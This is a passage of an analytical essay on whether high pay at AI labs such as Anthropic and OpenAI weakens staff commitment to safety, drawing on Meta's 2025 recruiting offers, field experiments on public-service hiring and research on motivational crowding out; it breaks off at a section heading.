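AI safety nonprofits would be the best place to look for a mission discount, because people have little reason besides the mission to work at one. There appear to be no comparable pay data for them or for the government institutes. If a nonprofit paid someone $200,000 and a lab job would pay $850,000, the discount would be about 76%, three times Stern's, but only if a lab would have hired that person.

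The best-documented job moves by people worried about AI are to higher-paying jobs. Carlsmith and Karnofsky moved from a grantmaker to Anthropic, and Carlini chose Anthropic over starting a nonprofit. Moves to lower-paying jobs may be more common than they appear, since few people write about a researcher who leaves a lab for a small charity.

### Whether equal pay means that staff don't care

Maxime Riché has argued, based on pay, that safety must matter little to most of Anthropic's staff. If they valued the company's focus on safety, Riché reasons, it could pay them less than OpenAI does and still attract them. But as far as outsiders can tell, the two companies pay about the same and hire equally skilled people. Riché also forecast that Anthropic's staff would revolt, as OpenAI's did in 2023, if executives knowingly lowered the value of the shares by putting safety ahead of speed.

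Riché suggested in reply that Anthropic may recruit only among people concerned about safety, and may have to pay extra because there are so few of them. The extra could happen to equal the discount they accept. Another participant doubted that scarce motivation raises pay at all, since SpaceX also looks for people who believe in its mission, and they put up with worse conditions because of it. Riché came to think it would be suspicious if the premium and the discount cancelled exactly, but that if they cancelled partly, any pay difference between the labs would be harder to see.

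They also discussed whether staff worried about AI might be worth more. Riché doubted it, arguing that everyone hired at this level is already highly driven. The other participant replied that much of an engineer's work is hard to measure, so it matters whether someone wants the mission to succeed or only to look good to managers.

The argument about the small pool is stronger than either of them made it, and it doesn't depend on a coincidence. Suppose a lab needs 100 researchers, and 60 care enough about its mission to come for $700,000. The lab can't find any more like them, and the other 40 it hires will come only for the $1 million a rival would pay. If the lab pays everyone at the same level the same amount, as Anthropic reportedly does, it has to pay all 100 $1 million. Its pay then matches the rival's, even though most of its researchers would have worked there for 30% less.

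Equal pay is therefore evidence about the last people a lab needed to hire, who are probably the least concerned. When Anthropic was small, it could perhaps fill its jobs with people concerned enough to accept lower pay. With 5,300 employees, it almost certainly can't. Competition from another lab with a similar mission would also remove the pay discount, however much staff cared about the mission. Riché's evidence therefore supports the conclusion that many of Anthropic's staff would not work there for less, but it can't show that this is true of most of them.

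The forecast of a revolt has been only partly tested. In 2026 both companies took steps to pause training, partly because staff had asked them to, but the shares held their value.

### Meta's offers in the summer of 2025

The best researchers were highly paid before Meta started bidding for them. Early in 2025, a venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?* estimated their pay at $5 million or more a year, and thought that lab staff might be more willing than their bosses to make sacrifices for their values. Meta's recruiting tested this idea that summer, when it sought people from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new "superintelligence" team.

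The figures for the offers come mostly from rivals and unnamed sources, and Meta disputed Altman's claim of $100 million signing bonuses. The biggest offer reported in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) was $250 million over four years, to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. Mann, the Anthropic co-founder, believed the $100 million offers were real and called them "pretty cheap", according to Wccftech. He also said he couldn't blame anyone for considering one.

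Quartz reported that Meta had hired four senior OpenAI researchers within a week, and by August Fortune (2025) had counted at least seven hires from OpenAI. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* reports that Chen said he and Altman were working around the clock to talk to people with offers, and that the company was "recalibrating comp".

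Altman wrote to OpenAI's researchers about Meta's recruiting at the end of June. *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg's AI recruitment drive* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him calling Meta's behavior "somewhat distasteful". His best-known line was "Missionaries will beat mercenaries". He also wrote that Meta had not hired OpenAI's top people and had gone quite far down its list.

In the same memo, Altman told staff that OpenAI was reviewing pay for its whole research organization, according to Gizmodo. He also told them that OpenAI's stock had "much, much more upside" than Meta's, in a passage that TipRanks took from WIRED's report. Altman may have believed what he said about missionaries, but he evidently didn't want to rely on it. OpenAI's reported valuation rose from $500 billion that October to $1.25 trillion in November 2026, so staff who stayed because they believed him about the stock did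 well.

Anthropic, by contrast, refused to answer individual offers. Amodei wrote to all staff that doing so would "compromise our compensation principles," Entrepreneur reported. Besides fairness, Anthropic had a practical reason to refuse, since a lab that matches outside offers gives its largest raises to the people who seem readiest to leave, and everyone else soon learns to collect offers. Still, refusing was a risk that Altman avoided. Amodei said that Meta had hired "a lot fewer" people from Anthropic than from other companies, so Anthropic did lose some staff to Meta.

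Some people also took the money and then left. In August 2025, WIRED reported that two researchers had returned to OpenAI after less than a month on Meta's new team. Such quick departures suggest that something about the job mattered more to them than the pay, though it may not have been concern about the dangers of AI.

### What it cost to refuse

Anthropic's share price has since risen so much that refusing Meta may have been the better financial choice. The listing price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). In mid-2025, its last completed funding round had valued it at $61.5 billion, and it was negotiating another at $170 billion.

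The value of each share rose by less than the value of the company, because Anthropic issued new shares along the way. It raised $65 billion in May 2026 alone, at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). The estimates below assume that the number of shares grew by a quarter between mid-2025 and the listing. (The average option price of $2.91 that Cameron reports is no help here, because it covers options from every year.)

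| Company value used to price the grant in mid-2025 | Rise in value per share by the listing | A $2 million grant at $83 a share | Part vested by the listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $61.5 billion | 19.5 times | $39 million | $12 million |
| $170 billion | 7.1 times | $14 million | $4 million |

The last column assumes the grant dates from July 2025 and vests on Mira's schedule. Even in the better case, a new recruit with a $2 million grant ended up with far less than $100 million. But Meta probably didn't offer $100 million to many people with grants that small.

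Suppose Tomas, a senior researcher, has Anthropic equity worth $8 million at the $61.5 billion valuation, half of it vested, and Meta offers him $100 million over four years. He keeps the vested half whatever he decides, so it shouldn't affect his choice. If he leaves, he loses the unvested half. If he stays until it all vests, that half is worth $78 million at the listing price. This is $22 million less than Meta's offer, but new grants from Anthropic could easily make up the difference.

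In July 2025 Tomas could not have known any of this. If he had heard about the $170 billion round, he might have valued his unvested shares at about $11 million, which still meant giving up $89 million by staying. He could justify that on financial grounds alone only if he expected the shares to rise about ninefold.

So the later rise in the share price doesn't explain why someone would refuse a firm offer of $100 million, though it could easily explain why they would refuse a smaller one. If Meta had offered Tomas $10 million, staying would have looked slightly better even at the time. Nobody has published the offers alongside what each person stood to lose, and some of the people Amodei praised had refused even to talk to Zuckerberg, so they may never have learned how much they were turning down.

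Tomas might also have refused for reasons unrelated to the danger of AI. He already had $4 million in vested shares, so another $89 million would have changed his life less than it might seem. He might have liked his colleagues or disliked Meta. He might have thought that Anthropic would build the more important models, which is a kind of mission but doesn't necessarily involve worry about AI. The refusals are good evidence that money doesn't decide everything for senior researchers, but weaker evidence that they refused out of fear of AI.

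### Who leaves for whom

People often cite job moves as evidence that researchers prefer the lab with the stronger mission. The most quoted figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire, which published them in 2025, before Meta's summer offers. In those figures, Anthropic had the highest retention rate and Meta the lowest. SignalFire also reported that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one.

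Ratios like these depend heavily on the sizes of the companies. If a lab with 4,000 engineers and a lab with 1,000 each lose 2% of them to the other, 80 people go one way and 20 the other, a ratio of four to one even though the two workforces are equally loyal. Anthropic was much smaller, so a raw count of moves would have made it look more attractive to staff than it was. It was also growing fast and had more jobs to offer for its size.

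Growth can also inflate retention rates. Suppose two labs each lose 1.5% of their recent hires every month. A lab that hired them all a year ago has kept 83%, while one that hired them six months ago has kept 91%. A difference in hiring dates could therefore easily account for the gap between Anthropic's 80% and DeepMind's 78%. The gap between Anthropic and Meta is harder to explain this way, but Meta also differs from Anthropic in its products, its managers and how soon its staff can sell their shares.

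There seem to be no newer ratios than SignalFire's, but some individual moves in 2026 are informative. Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, recalls that DeepMind once boasted that nobody ever left. In June it lost two of its best-known researchers within 48 hours, and Google's shares fell by more than 5%. David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees, had already left to found a start-up.

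One of the two was Noam Shazeer, who went to OpenAI. He had quit Google once before, in 2021, because it was too slow to turn his chatbot into a product. Google rehired him in 2024 through a deal that reportedly cost $2.7 billion, so he almost certainly didn't need higher pay. If he moved for a mission, his history suggests it was to build AI faster.

The other was John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins and left for Anthropic. Kahn describes a sense that science had become less of a priority at DeepMind, which would be a good reason for a scientist to leave. But Jumper announced the move less than a month after investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and five months before it listed at $1.5 trillion.

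## Does high pay change who applies, and can labs tell?

Dilution begins with who applies, and the cleanest way to test for it is to advertise the same job on different terms, randomly assign who sees which advertisement, and compare the applicants. No AI lab appears to have done this, but economists have done it for public-service jobs in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia. Those jobs paid at most about $500 a month, so the effects at a lab would differ in size, though they might have the same causes.

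### A higher salary in Mexico

In 2011 the Mexican government set out to hire 350 development agents for some of its poorest municipalities. It advertised in 106 places, offering 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) in 65 of them, chosen at random, and 3,750 pesos in the rest. In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi compared the 2,254 people who sat the entrance exam.

The higher salary attracted abler applicants to the government jobs, seemingly without any loss of motivation. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their last jobs than those who applied at the lower salary, and they did better on a reasoning test. They also scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on an index of public service motivation, based on their agreement with 40 statements about matters such as compassion and social justice.

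The applicants' past behavior is less reassuring. About 60% of those offered the lower salary had done charity work in the past year, and the share was nearly 10 percentage points lower among those offered the higher salary. Volunteering was about equally common in both groups. Dal Bó and colleagues think applicants mostly told the truth, because they had signed an honor code and named former employers, and their answers showed no obvious pattern of manipulation. But a former employer can't confirm that someone believes in social justice. More capable applicants may also have been better at guessing what a government recruiter wanted to hear.

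In theory, higher pay could make the applicant pool either more or less motivated. Dal Bó and colleagues assume that people apply if the salary plus the satisfaction of public service is worth more to them than what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose outside earnings are spread evenly from zero to $100,000, and at every level of earnings half of people would give up $20,000 a year to do the work and the other half would give up nothing. A salary of $40,000 attracts 60% of the motivated people and 40% of the others, so 60% of applicants are motivated. A salary of $80,000 attracts all of the motivated people and 80% of the others, so the motivated share falls to 56%.

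Suppose instead that the people who care most could also earn most elsewhere. One person could earn $40,000 elsewhere and would give up $20,000 of it to do this job, while another could earn $100,000 and would give up $50,000. A salary of $25,000 attracts only the first person. Raising it to $60,000 also attracts the second, who cares more.

### Advertised earnings in Uganda

BRAC, a large development charity, recruits women in Ugandan villages to visit households, check on pregnant women and sell goods such as soap and salt. The women get no salary but keep a small profit on what they sell. At the time of the study, this profit ranged from 7,000 to 200,000 shillings a month (about $2 to $59) and averaged 30,000. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) randomly varied which of these three true figures appeared on the leaflet advertising the job in each village, while the job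 itself stayed the same.

The highest advertised earnings drew about three applicants per vacancy and the lowest about two, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*. The advertised amount also affected who applied. Deserranno (2020), in *Essays in Development*, reports that women who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply when they saw the highest amount rather than the lowest, while women who had volunteered were 36% less likely to.

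The difference persisted among the 301 women BRAC hired. When Deserranno invited them to donate privately to a public health charity, those recruited with the highest figure gave 55% less than those recruited with the lowest. They were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Some of them probably quit because they earned less than they had hoped. But adjusting for how much the women cared about others shrank the gap in quitting by 40%, and the rest could have been due to chance. The women recruited with the lowest figure did more checks on pregnant women and new mothers, and got better evaluations.

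A separate experiment with 6,845 women suggests why the volunteers stayed away. Of those who saw the lowest earnings figure, 40% thought that people did the job more to earn money than to improve health, compared with 47% of those who saw the highest. Bénabou and Tirole proposed in 2003 that people infer what a job is like from its pay, though here the inference put people off before they had started. J-PAL reports that BRAC now plays down the earnings and presents the job as volunteering.

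### Career prospects in Zambia

In 2010 Zambia's government began hiring two health workers for each of 167 remote communities. In half of 48 districts, chosen at random, it put up posters inviting people to "gain skills and boost your career". In the other half the posters asked, "Want to serve your community?" Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues followed the applicants through hiring and into the job (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, 2020). All the recruits trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so any later difference between the groups should come from who was recruited.

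The career poster attracted applicants with better exam results than the other poster did. They scored a little lower on concern for the community, 2.34 against 2.51, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The score combined applicants' plans to stay in the community with their choice among pictures of overlapping circles labeled "self" and "community". Among the people the selection panels hired, both groups averaged 2.55. If the panels had chosen at random, the averages would have been about 2.46 with the career poster and 2.54 with the other.

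The panels gave most weight to exam results and only a little to concern for the community. Ashraf and colleagues explain that this was enough to screen out most of the less caring applicants. People with excellent grades could earn more in private business, so they would apply for a modest government job only if they cared about the work. Weaker applicants had less to give up, so some applied without caring as much, but the panels mostly rejected them for their grades.

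The recruits from the career poster made 29% more household visits over 18 months, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower where they worked. The best combination of measured traits explained less than half of the difference in visits, so the poster had attracted people with some useful quality that the exam and questionnaire didn't detect.

### Why the results differ, and which of them fits a lab

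Deserranno attributes the different results to what applicants already knew. In Mexico and Zambia, a familiar employer offered a salaried job with one kind of task. In the Ugandan villages, BRAC and the job were both new, and the work combined charity with shopkeeping, so applicants took the earnings figure as a clue to which part mattered more. Deserranno also suggests that the Ugandan women may have differed too little in education and income for better pay to attract more able applicants.

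The employers also hired differently. BRAC had only two or three applicants per job, so when experienced volunteers stayed away, it had little chance of finding others. The Zambian panels interviewed nearly five people per post and could choose the best. Mexico's government made offers at random to applicants who passed the reasoning test, so that experiment can't show whether a careful recruiter would have ended up with more motivated staff.

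Applicants to a well-known lab, like applicants to the Mexican government, have plenty of evidence besides pay about what the employer does, so they probably learn little from high pay alone. But a lab's work combines public benefit with selling a product, as BRAC's did, and a researcher who can't tell which comes first might interpret high pay as the Ugandan women did.

The Zambian result is the most encouraging for labs, which also have many applicants and choose the most able. But it depends on those applicants having better-paid options elsewhere. Suppose Leah could earn $1 million a year at other companies, and Omar, who is less able, could earn $400,000. If a lab pays $600,000, Omar may come for the money, but Leah will come only if the mission is worth at least $400,000 a year to her. By hiring the most able applicants, the lab also gets people who care about the mission. If it pays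 $1.1 million, Leah may come for the money too, and the lab can no longer infer her motive from her ability.

Anthropic may have been in the first position in 2021, when it was small and its shares might have turned out to be worthless. It is now in the second, as the reputed highest payer in the industry. Dilution can therefore happen at a rich lab even if as many committed people apply as before, because they can become harder to find among the other applicants.

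### Low pay as a screen

Screening means hiring in a way that reveals a motive applicants could otherwise fake. Low pay does this without anyone having to ask about motives. An offer of $600,000 is low for someone of Leah's ability, so everyone that able who doesn't care about the mission turns it down.

Low pay also turns away some people who care about the mission. A researcher as able as Leah who valued the mission at $300,000 a year would decline, while Omar, who may not care about it at all, would accept. Officials often argue for keeping the rewards of public service low so that only committed people apply. In Zambia, that reasoning would have led officials to choose the community poster, and the villages would have had fewer visits and more underweight children.

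A lab that must match its rivals' pay, whether to keep people like Leah or to fill thousands of jobs, loses this screen altogether, because people who want only money can earn as much there as anywhere else. The Next Web concluded that once every lab can pay millions, mission is the only thing that sets one apart, and money can't be used to verify it. Labs can then only ask people what they care about.

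### Anthropic's culture interview

Every candidate at Anthropic goes through a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant told Axios in August 2026 that the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up building AI because it was too dangerous, and its stock fell to zero as a result. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee said the company suggests questions but doesn't fully script them, which could explain the difference. Interviewers also ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced.

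Accounts differ on when the stock question began. Two former employees said it had not been part of the hiring process before, while posts on Blind, an anonymous site where people discuss their workplaces, date it to 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said the company had a culture interview "since day one", but the stock question could have been added later. Interviewers choose their own words, so some may have asked it long before others. If the posts are right, Anthropic was asking about the stock well before August 2026, when Axios first reported Dario Amodei's worry about new recruits.

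Anthropic doesn't negotiate pay, so applicants who mainly want money can't reveal it by haggling, and committed applicants can't prove their commitment by offering to work for less.

One candidate wrote on Blind that they had honestly told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a self-sustaining business. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," they added. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* reports that failing this round all but ends an application.

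Applicants therefore prepare, and Bloomberg Tech described a cottage industry of coaches who tell them, among other things, what types of questions to expect. The Decoder reports that some of those who pay for coaching spend $4,600 on average. Aline Lerner, who founded a company that sells interview practice, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if your salary then rises by $200,000. On those figures, coaching pays for itself within a year, on average, if it raises the chance of an offer by just 2.3 percentage points. Axios took the spending as a sign that applicants expect to earn a lot. They surely do, but someone desperate to make AI safe would have just as much reason to hire a coach.

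### What an answer can reveal

Suppose 40% of applicants are committed to the mission and the rest want the pay. The interviewer hopes to hear that the applicant would accept losing everything if safety required it. How much the interviewer learns from this answer depends on what share of each group gives it.

| Situation | Committed applicants who give the answer | Other applicants who give it | Committed share of those who give it |
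| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has prepared | 95% | 30% | 68% |
| Everyone knows which answer the interviewer wants | 95% | 90% | 41% |
| The same, but some committed applicants admit that they would mind | 80% | 90% | 37% |

The question works well when no applicant has prepared for it. Once all applicants know which answer the interviewer wants, hearing that answer raises the chance that an applicant is committed only from 40% to 41%. In the last case the question does harm, because it favors applicants who say what the interviewer wants to hear over those who say what they think. The Blind user's answer would fail a strict version of this test, though someone can hate the idea of losing their savings and still vote to shut the company down.

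Exponent, a coaching company, warns applicants in its *Anthropic culture guide* to expect several minutes of follow-up on a single question. This makes faking harder, because someone who learned the right phrases last week may run out of things to say sooner than someone who has thought about the dangers of AI for years. But the guide also helps applicants prepare. It describes a strong candidate as one who takes responsibility for mistakes and habitually considers the risks that could follow from their work, so applicants know which habits to display. A researcher who finds AI risk fascinating but wouldn't give up any pay because of it could also answer follow-up questions at length.

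Even a sincere answer has limits, because applicants own none of the stock when they are interviewed and have to predict how they would feel if they were richer. They may feel differently four years later with $10 million in shares.

### Screens that cost something

A sacrifice is harder to fake than an answer, but it separates applicants only if people who want money would rather go elsewhere than make it. How large it must be depends on what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a lab offers a researcher $1 million a year. If a rival has offered the same, someone who wants only money gains nothing by choosing this lab, and asking them to sacrifice $50,000 is enough to send them to the rival. If their best alternative pays $300,000, the lab's job is worth an extra $700,000 a year to them, and they would give up $50,000 or even $500,000 to get it. Asking for a sacrifice therefore works best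 for screening the few people whom every lab wants, and works badly for the many who would earn far less elsewhere.

The Ugandan experiment gives some reason to trust past sacrifices as a sign of who will stay. Women who had volunteered in health care were 13 percentage points less likely to quit than those who hadn't. Those who donated one standard deviation more than average were 6.3 points less likely to quit. But the donations were private, and neither group knew that an economist would use these choices to predict how long they would stay. Applicants who knew that a lab rewarded such sacrifices would make more of them.

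Low-paid safety work is the best evidence of motive if the applicant did it before anyone could expect it to lead to a fortune. Someone who studied AI risk on a charity's salary in 2016 probably cared about it. A year at a safety nonprofit in 2026 is weaker evidence, because it may be the easiest way into a lab. Screening for such work would wrongly exclude people who had debts or a family to support, people who became worried only recently, and specialists whom no nonprofit was hiring. It would also have counted against Carlini, who came from Google DeepMind.

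A lab could instead favor applicants who had made large donations they couldn't take back. This would exclude people with little money, people who give their time, and people who don't trust the available charities. It could also exclude someone who is saving so they can afford to resign in protest. A rich applicant with no interest in the mission could make such a donation too. Gifts made after joining are weaker evidence of motive at Anthropic than elsewhere, since the company's donation match makes giving cheaper.

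Offering applicants a choice between cash and shares would at least be an easy screen to run. Suppose a lab offers $1.5 million in cash or $2 million in shares. Taking the cash looks like a sacrifice to stay independent, but a selfish applicant would also take it if they expected the share price to halve. A committed applicant might take the shares to give them away, as Carlsmith said he might do with much of his equity. The choice is therefore weak evidence of motive, but unlike the other screens, it leaves anyone who takes the cash with less to lose from a delay, whatever their reason.

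For safety staff, a long record of sacrifices made before the boom is probably the best of these signals, as long as the lab treats it as one piece of evidence and not as a requirement. Few applicants will have such a record, and no one else can build one now.

### Whether screening breeds uniform opinion

According to The Next Web, critics mock interviews as "cult-like" when they test whether candidates fear AI enough. The serious worry is that if a lab hires only people who share its view of the danger, they may all make the same mistake, with nobody to point it out. In Bénabou's model of groupthink, a lone realist among people in denial has little reason to stay realistic, so a lab should want to hire several people who don't share its view.

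Fear of AI is also a poor measure of motive. An interviewer who looks for it would reject an applicant who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but is willing to give up a great deal to prevent one. The same interviewer would hire someone who is terrified of AI but is joining for the money.

Anthropic's public statements suggest that it wants independent thinking rather than agreement. Its careers page, *Join the team*, says that its work demands "diverse expertise and perspectives", and The Decoder reports that it expects candidates to think critically about the company. The stock question is fairly consistent with this. It asks what a person would accept if safety required it, and they can answer without saying how likely that is. But the same careers page calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions", and Anthropic decides which candidates have thought critically in the right way.

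The interview evidently doesn't ensure loyalty to management. Coxon must have gone through some version of it in 2026 and still resigned in protest within months. Staff more likely agree that Anthropic should be building frontier models but disagree about nearly everything else. The interview is probably not the main cause of that agreement, because people who think nobody should build such models rarely apply.

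## Does pay weaken motivation people already have?

A lab can at best learn from a hiring interview what an applicant cares about that day. Crowding out, in which pay weakens motivation people already have, would happen later, to people who were sincere when they joined. Nobody appears to have tested for it at an AI lab, but psychologists and economists have looked for it among students solving puzzles, parents collecting toddlers from day care and Swiss residents facing a proposed nuclear waste site.

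Psychologists usually pay people to do a task for a while, then stop and check whether they do less of it than people who were never paid. Economists more often look at what people do while the money is still on offer. Critics of lab pay worry that staff who are paid for years may gradually stop caring about the danger of AI, which neither method measures directly.

### What happens when the pay stops

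*Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) describes a 1971 experiment in which the psychologist Edward Deci had college students play with a puzzle in three sessions. In the second session, only one of two groups earned money for solving the puzzle. In the third, nobody earned money, and the students who had earned it before spent less time on the puzzle than the others. Deci concluded that the money had weakened their interest.

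Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 experiments of this kind in a 1999 meta-analysis. When people expected a reward for doing a task, finishing it or doing it well, they later chose to spend less time on it. The average drop was 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, depending on what the reward was for. A drop of 0.40 would take a person of average interest to about the 34th percentile.

Judy Cameron and David Pierce had pooled about 100 experiments five years earlier and found little evidence that rewards harm intrinsic motivation. *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (Cameron and Pierce, 1996) argued that rewards harm it only under narrow, easily avoided conditions. *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001) called the pooled analysis seriously flawed. The same year, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*,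 a new meta-analysis from Cameron's side, again concluded that rewards are not harmful in general.

*When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (Promberger and Marteau, 2013) attributes much of the disagreement to which experiments each side counted. Rewards don't reduce people's interest in a dull task and may raise it. Suppose that 60 experiments with interesting tasks show an average drop of 0.4, and 40 with dull tasks show an average rise of 0.2. A reviewer who counted only the interesting tasks would report a drop of 0.4, while one who counted all 100 experiments would report a drop of only 0.16. Most safety researchers presumably find their work interesting, so the larger figure would be the relevant one for them.

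However, many of the experiments behind both conclusions were too small to be reliable. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022), in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, reviewed more than 100 tests and found that the typical sample was 15 people. Even with 15 people in each group, an experiment would detect a real drop of 0.4 standard deviations less than one time in five. The measured drop would have to be about 0.75 standard deviations, nearly double its true size, to be statistically significant. If journals mostly published the significant results, the literature would exaggerate the effect.

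None of the tests reported time spent, output and speed together. If people spend less time on puzzles but solve just as many, they have become faster, and an experimenter who records only the time could mistake this for lost interest.

Esteves-Sorenson and Broce ran their own version with people who had volunteered to taste and rate cookies and didn't know they were in an academic study. Madrian interviewed Esteves-Sorenson about the results in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*. In the first session, volunteers who learned they would earn 75 cents a cookie rated 62% more cookies than those who earned nothing. When the pay stopped in the second session, they still rated slightly more than those who had never been paid. Another group knew from the start that the pay would end after the first session, and their performance did not suffer either.

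The ratings seemed to become sloppier when the pay stopped without warning. Esteves-Sorenson attributes this to disappointment or retaliation, neither of which requires losing interest in the task. Staff at a lab whose share price collapsed might do worse work for the same reason, even if they were as worried about AI as before.

### Putting a price on a duty

Many safety staff think of their work as a duty. The best-known evidence on how pay affects a sense of duty comes from Switzerland, where Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site near their homes, then asked again with an offer of compensation. With the offer, acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% among 305 residents, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another survey of 206, according to figures from their 1997 paper cited in Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

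The offers ranged from $2,175 to $8,700 a person, and the amount made no difference. Pay can therefore crowd out motivation even when the sums are substantial, at least in survey answers. The residents may also have turned down the money because such a generous offer made the site seem more dangerous.

A larger experiment in Germany has the same ambiguity. Simora, in *The effect of financial compensation on the acceptance of power lines*, analyzed about 10,000 responses and found that offering money to households made people less willing to accept a new line nearby. Offering it to the whole community had no effect. Another version of the study, *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017), suggests that the money may have weakened people's wish to support the project, or may have alerted them to possible harms without reducing their motivation.

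Money can also change what people know about the rules. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six centers chosen at random began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those centers rose from an average of 8 a week to 16. When the centers dropped the fine twelve weeks later, the average rose further, to 19. At the four centers that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 to 8.

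People often cite the daycare fine as a case of a price replacing guilt. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest another explanation, in which parents may have felt as sorry for the waiting teacher as before. The contract didn't specify a penalty for lateness, so parents might have feared that a center would eventually refuse to keep their child. Once there was a fine, they were reassured that the worst penalty was $2.70, and they still knew this after the fine was removed.

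The result may not be very robust. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar day-care center to people online and asked how late they would be. Respondents expected to be late less often with a fine, and the fine didn't change how they judged lateness morally. But people can misjudge what they would do, so this is a weaker test than watching actual parents.

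A lab could have the Haifa problem if it set a small fine for carelessness, such as cutting a team's annual bonus by 1% for each safety review the team skipped. Engineers who had vaguely feared that skipping a review would end their careers would now know the penalty, and close to a deadline they might decide to accept it.

### When a little money is worse than none

Gneezy and Rustichini also ran two experiments on small rewards. In one, 160 students at the University of Haifa each received 60 shekels to take a 50-question reasoning test. Some got nothing more, while others earned an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. In the other, 90 pairs of high-school students went door to door collecting for charity. Some pairs were volunteers, and others were promised 1% or 10% of what they collected.

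| Extra reward | Average correct answers | | Share of donations | Average collected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.4 | | None | 239 shekels |
| 0.1 shekels per answer | 23.1 | | 1% | 154 shekels |
| 1 shekel per answer | 34.7 | | 10% | 219 shekels |
| 3 shekels per answer | 34.1 | | | |

In both experiments, people offered a tiny reward did worse than people offered none. On the test, people offered a larger reward did better than those offered none, but the pairs promised 10% of the donations they collected raised no more than the volunteers. If the charity had paid them out of the donations, it would have kept about 197 shekels from the average paid pair, compared with 239 from the average volunteer pair.

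The evidence is suggestive at best. If small rewards had no effect, each experiment would still show a gap this large between no reward and the smallest reward about one time in ten. Much of the difference came from people who did nothing. Eight of the 40 students on the lowest rate got no answers right, against four of those with no extra reward. Nine of the 30 pairs promised 1% collected nothing, against three of the volunteer pairs. But people giving up can't be the whole explanation, because the ten most successful pairs on 1% collected less than the ten most successful volunteer pairs.

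Managers might easily make the mistake of offering small payments that worsen results. Gneezy and Rustichini had 53 other students choose whether to pay a test-taker 0.1 shekels per answer out of their own earnings, and 87% chose to pay, even though test-takers did worse with that payment than with none.

Chao (2017), in *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, found that offering people a thank-you gift made them less likely to donate. He suggested that the gift drew their attention away from their own reasons for giving. Holzmeister and colleagues successfully replicated his online experiment in 2024.

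Whether a payment seems small depends on what else is at stake. Gneezy and Rustichini imagine a professor who receives $200 a month as compensation for a smaller office and is more annoyed than if no money had been offered. Similarly, a lab might offer its staff $5,000 for each serious flaw they find in a model. An evaluator with $10 million in shares would hardly notice the money, but might take the amount as a sign of how little the company values the work.

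### Settings where money did little harm

Field experiments that use real jobs and run longer have often found no crowding out. *A Field Experiment on Incentives for Prosocial Tasks*, by Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack, studied hairdressers and barbers in Zambia who sold condoms for a public health organization. The researchers randomly gave them a volunteer contract, a small or large payment for each sale, or a shop display that showed a star for each sale. Those who earned money sold no less than the volunteers, and those with the stars sold about twice as many as any other group.

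Ashraf and colleagues reported in *No Margin, no Mission?* (2014) that both money and stars had more effect on people who cared more about the cause. Crowding out would predict the opposite for money, since those people had the most motivation to lose. The effect of the stars also suggests that a lab could give an honor rather than money to staff who find a reason to delay a release.

Paying landowners in western Uganda to protect the environment also seems to have done no lasting harm to their motivation to protect it. Six years after the payments ended, Vorlaufer and colleagues (2023), in *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, offered people a choice of tree seedlings, some better for the environment than others. The original program had assigned the payments at random, so a difference in choices between the paid and unpaid groups would have been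 good evidence of crowding out, but they found none. No other experiment described here looked for an effect so long after payments stopped.

Promberger and Marteau found no crowding out in health programs either. In 19 studies, people offered money to stop smoking were more likely to quit while the offer lasted, and afterwards they were no less likely to stay off cigarettes than people who had never had the offer. Nine trials of payments for weight loss also found no harm after the payments ended. Students who had been paid to go to the gym kept going more often than others.

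These health results are weaker evidence about AI labs than their number suggests. Promberger and Marteau point out that crowding out mostly appears when people already do a lot of something, or when the payer and the recipient want different things. Smokers who sign up for such a program want to quit, and whoever pays them wants them to quit too. An evaluator at an AI lab differs from these smokers on both counts if they already work hard to find dangers and their employer loses revenue by acting on what they find.

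### Using the mission to get more work

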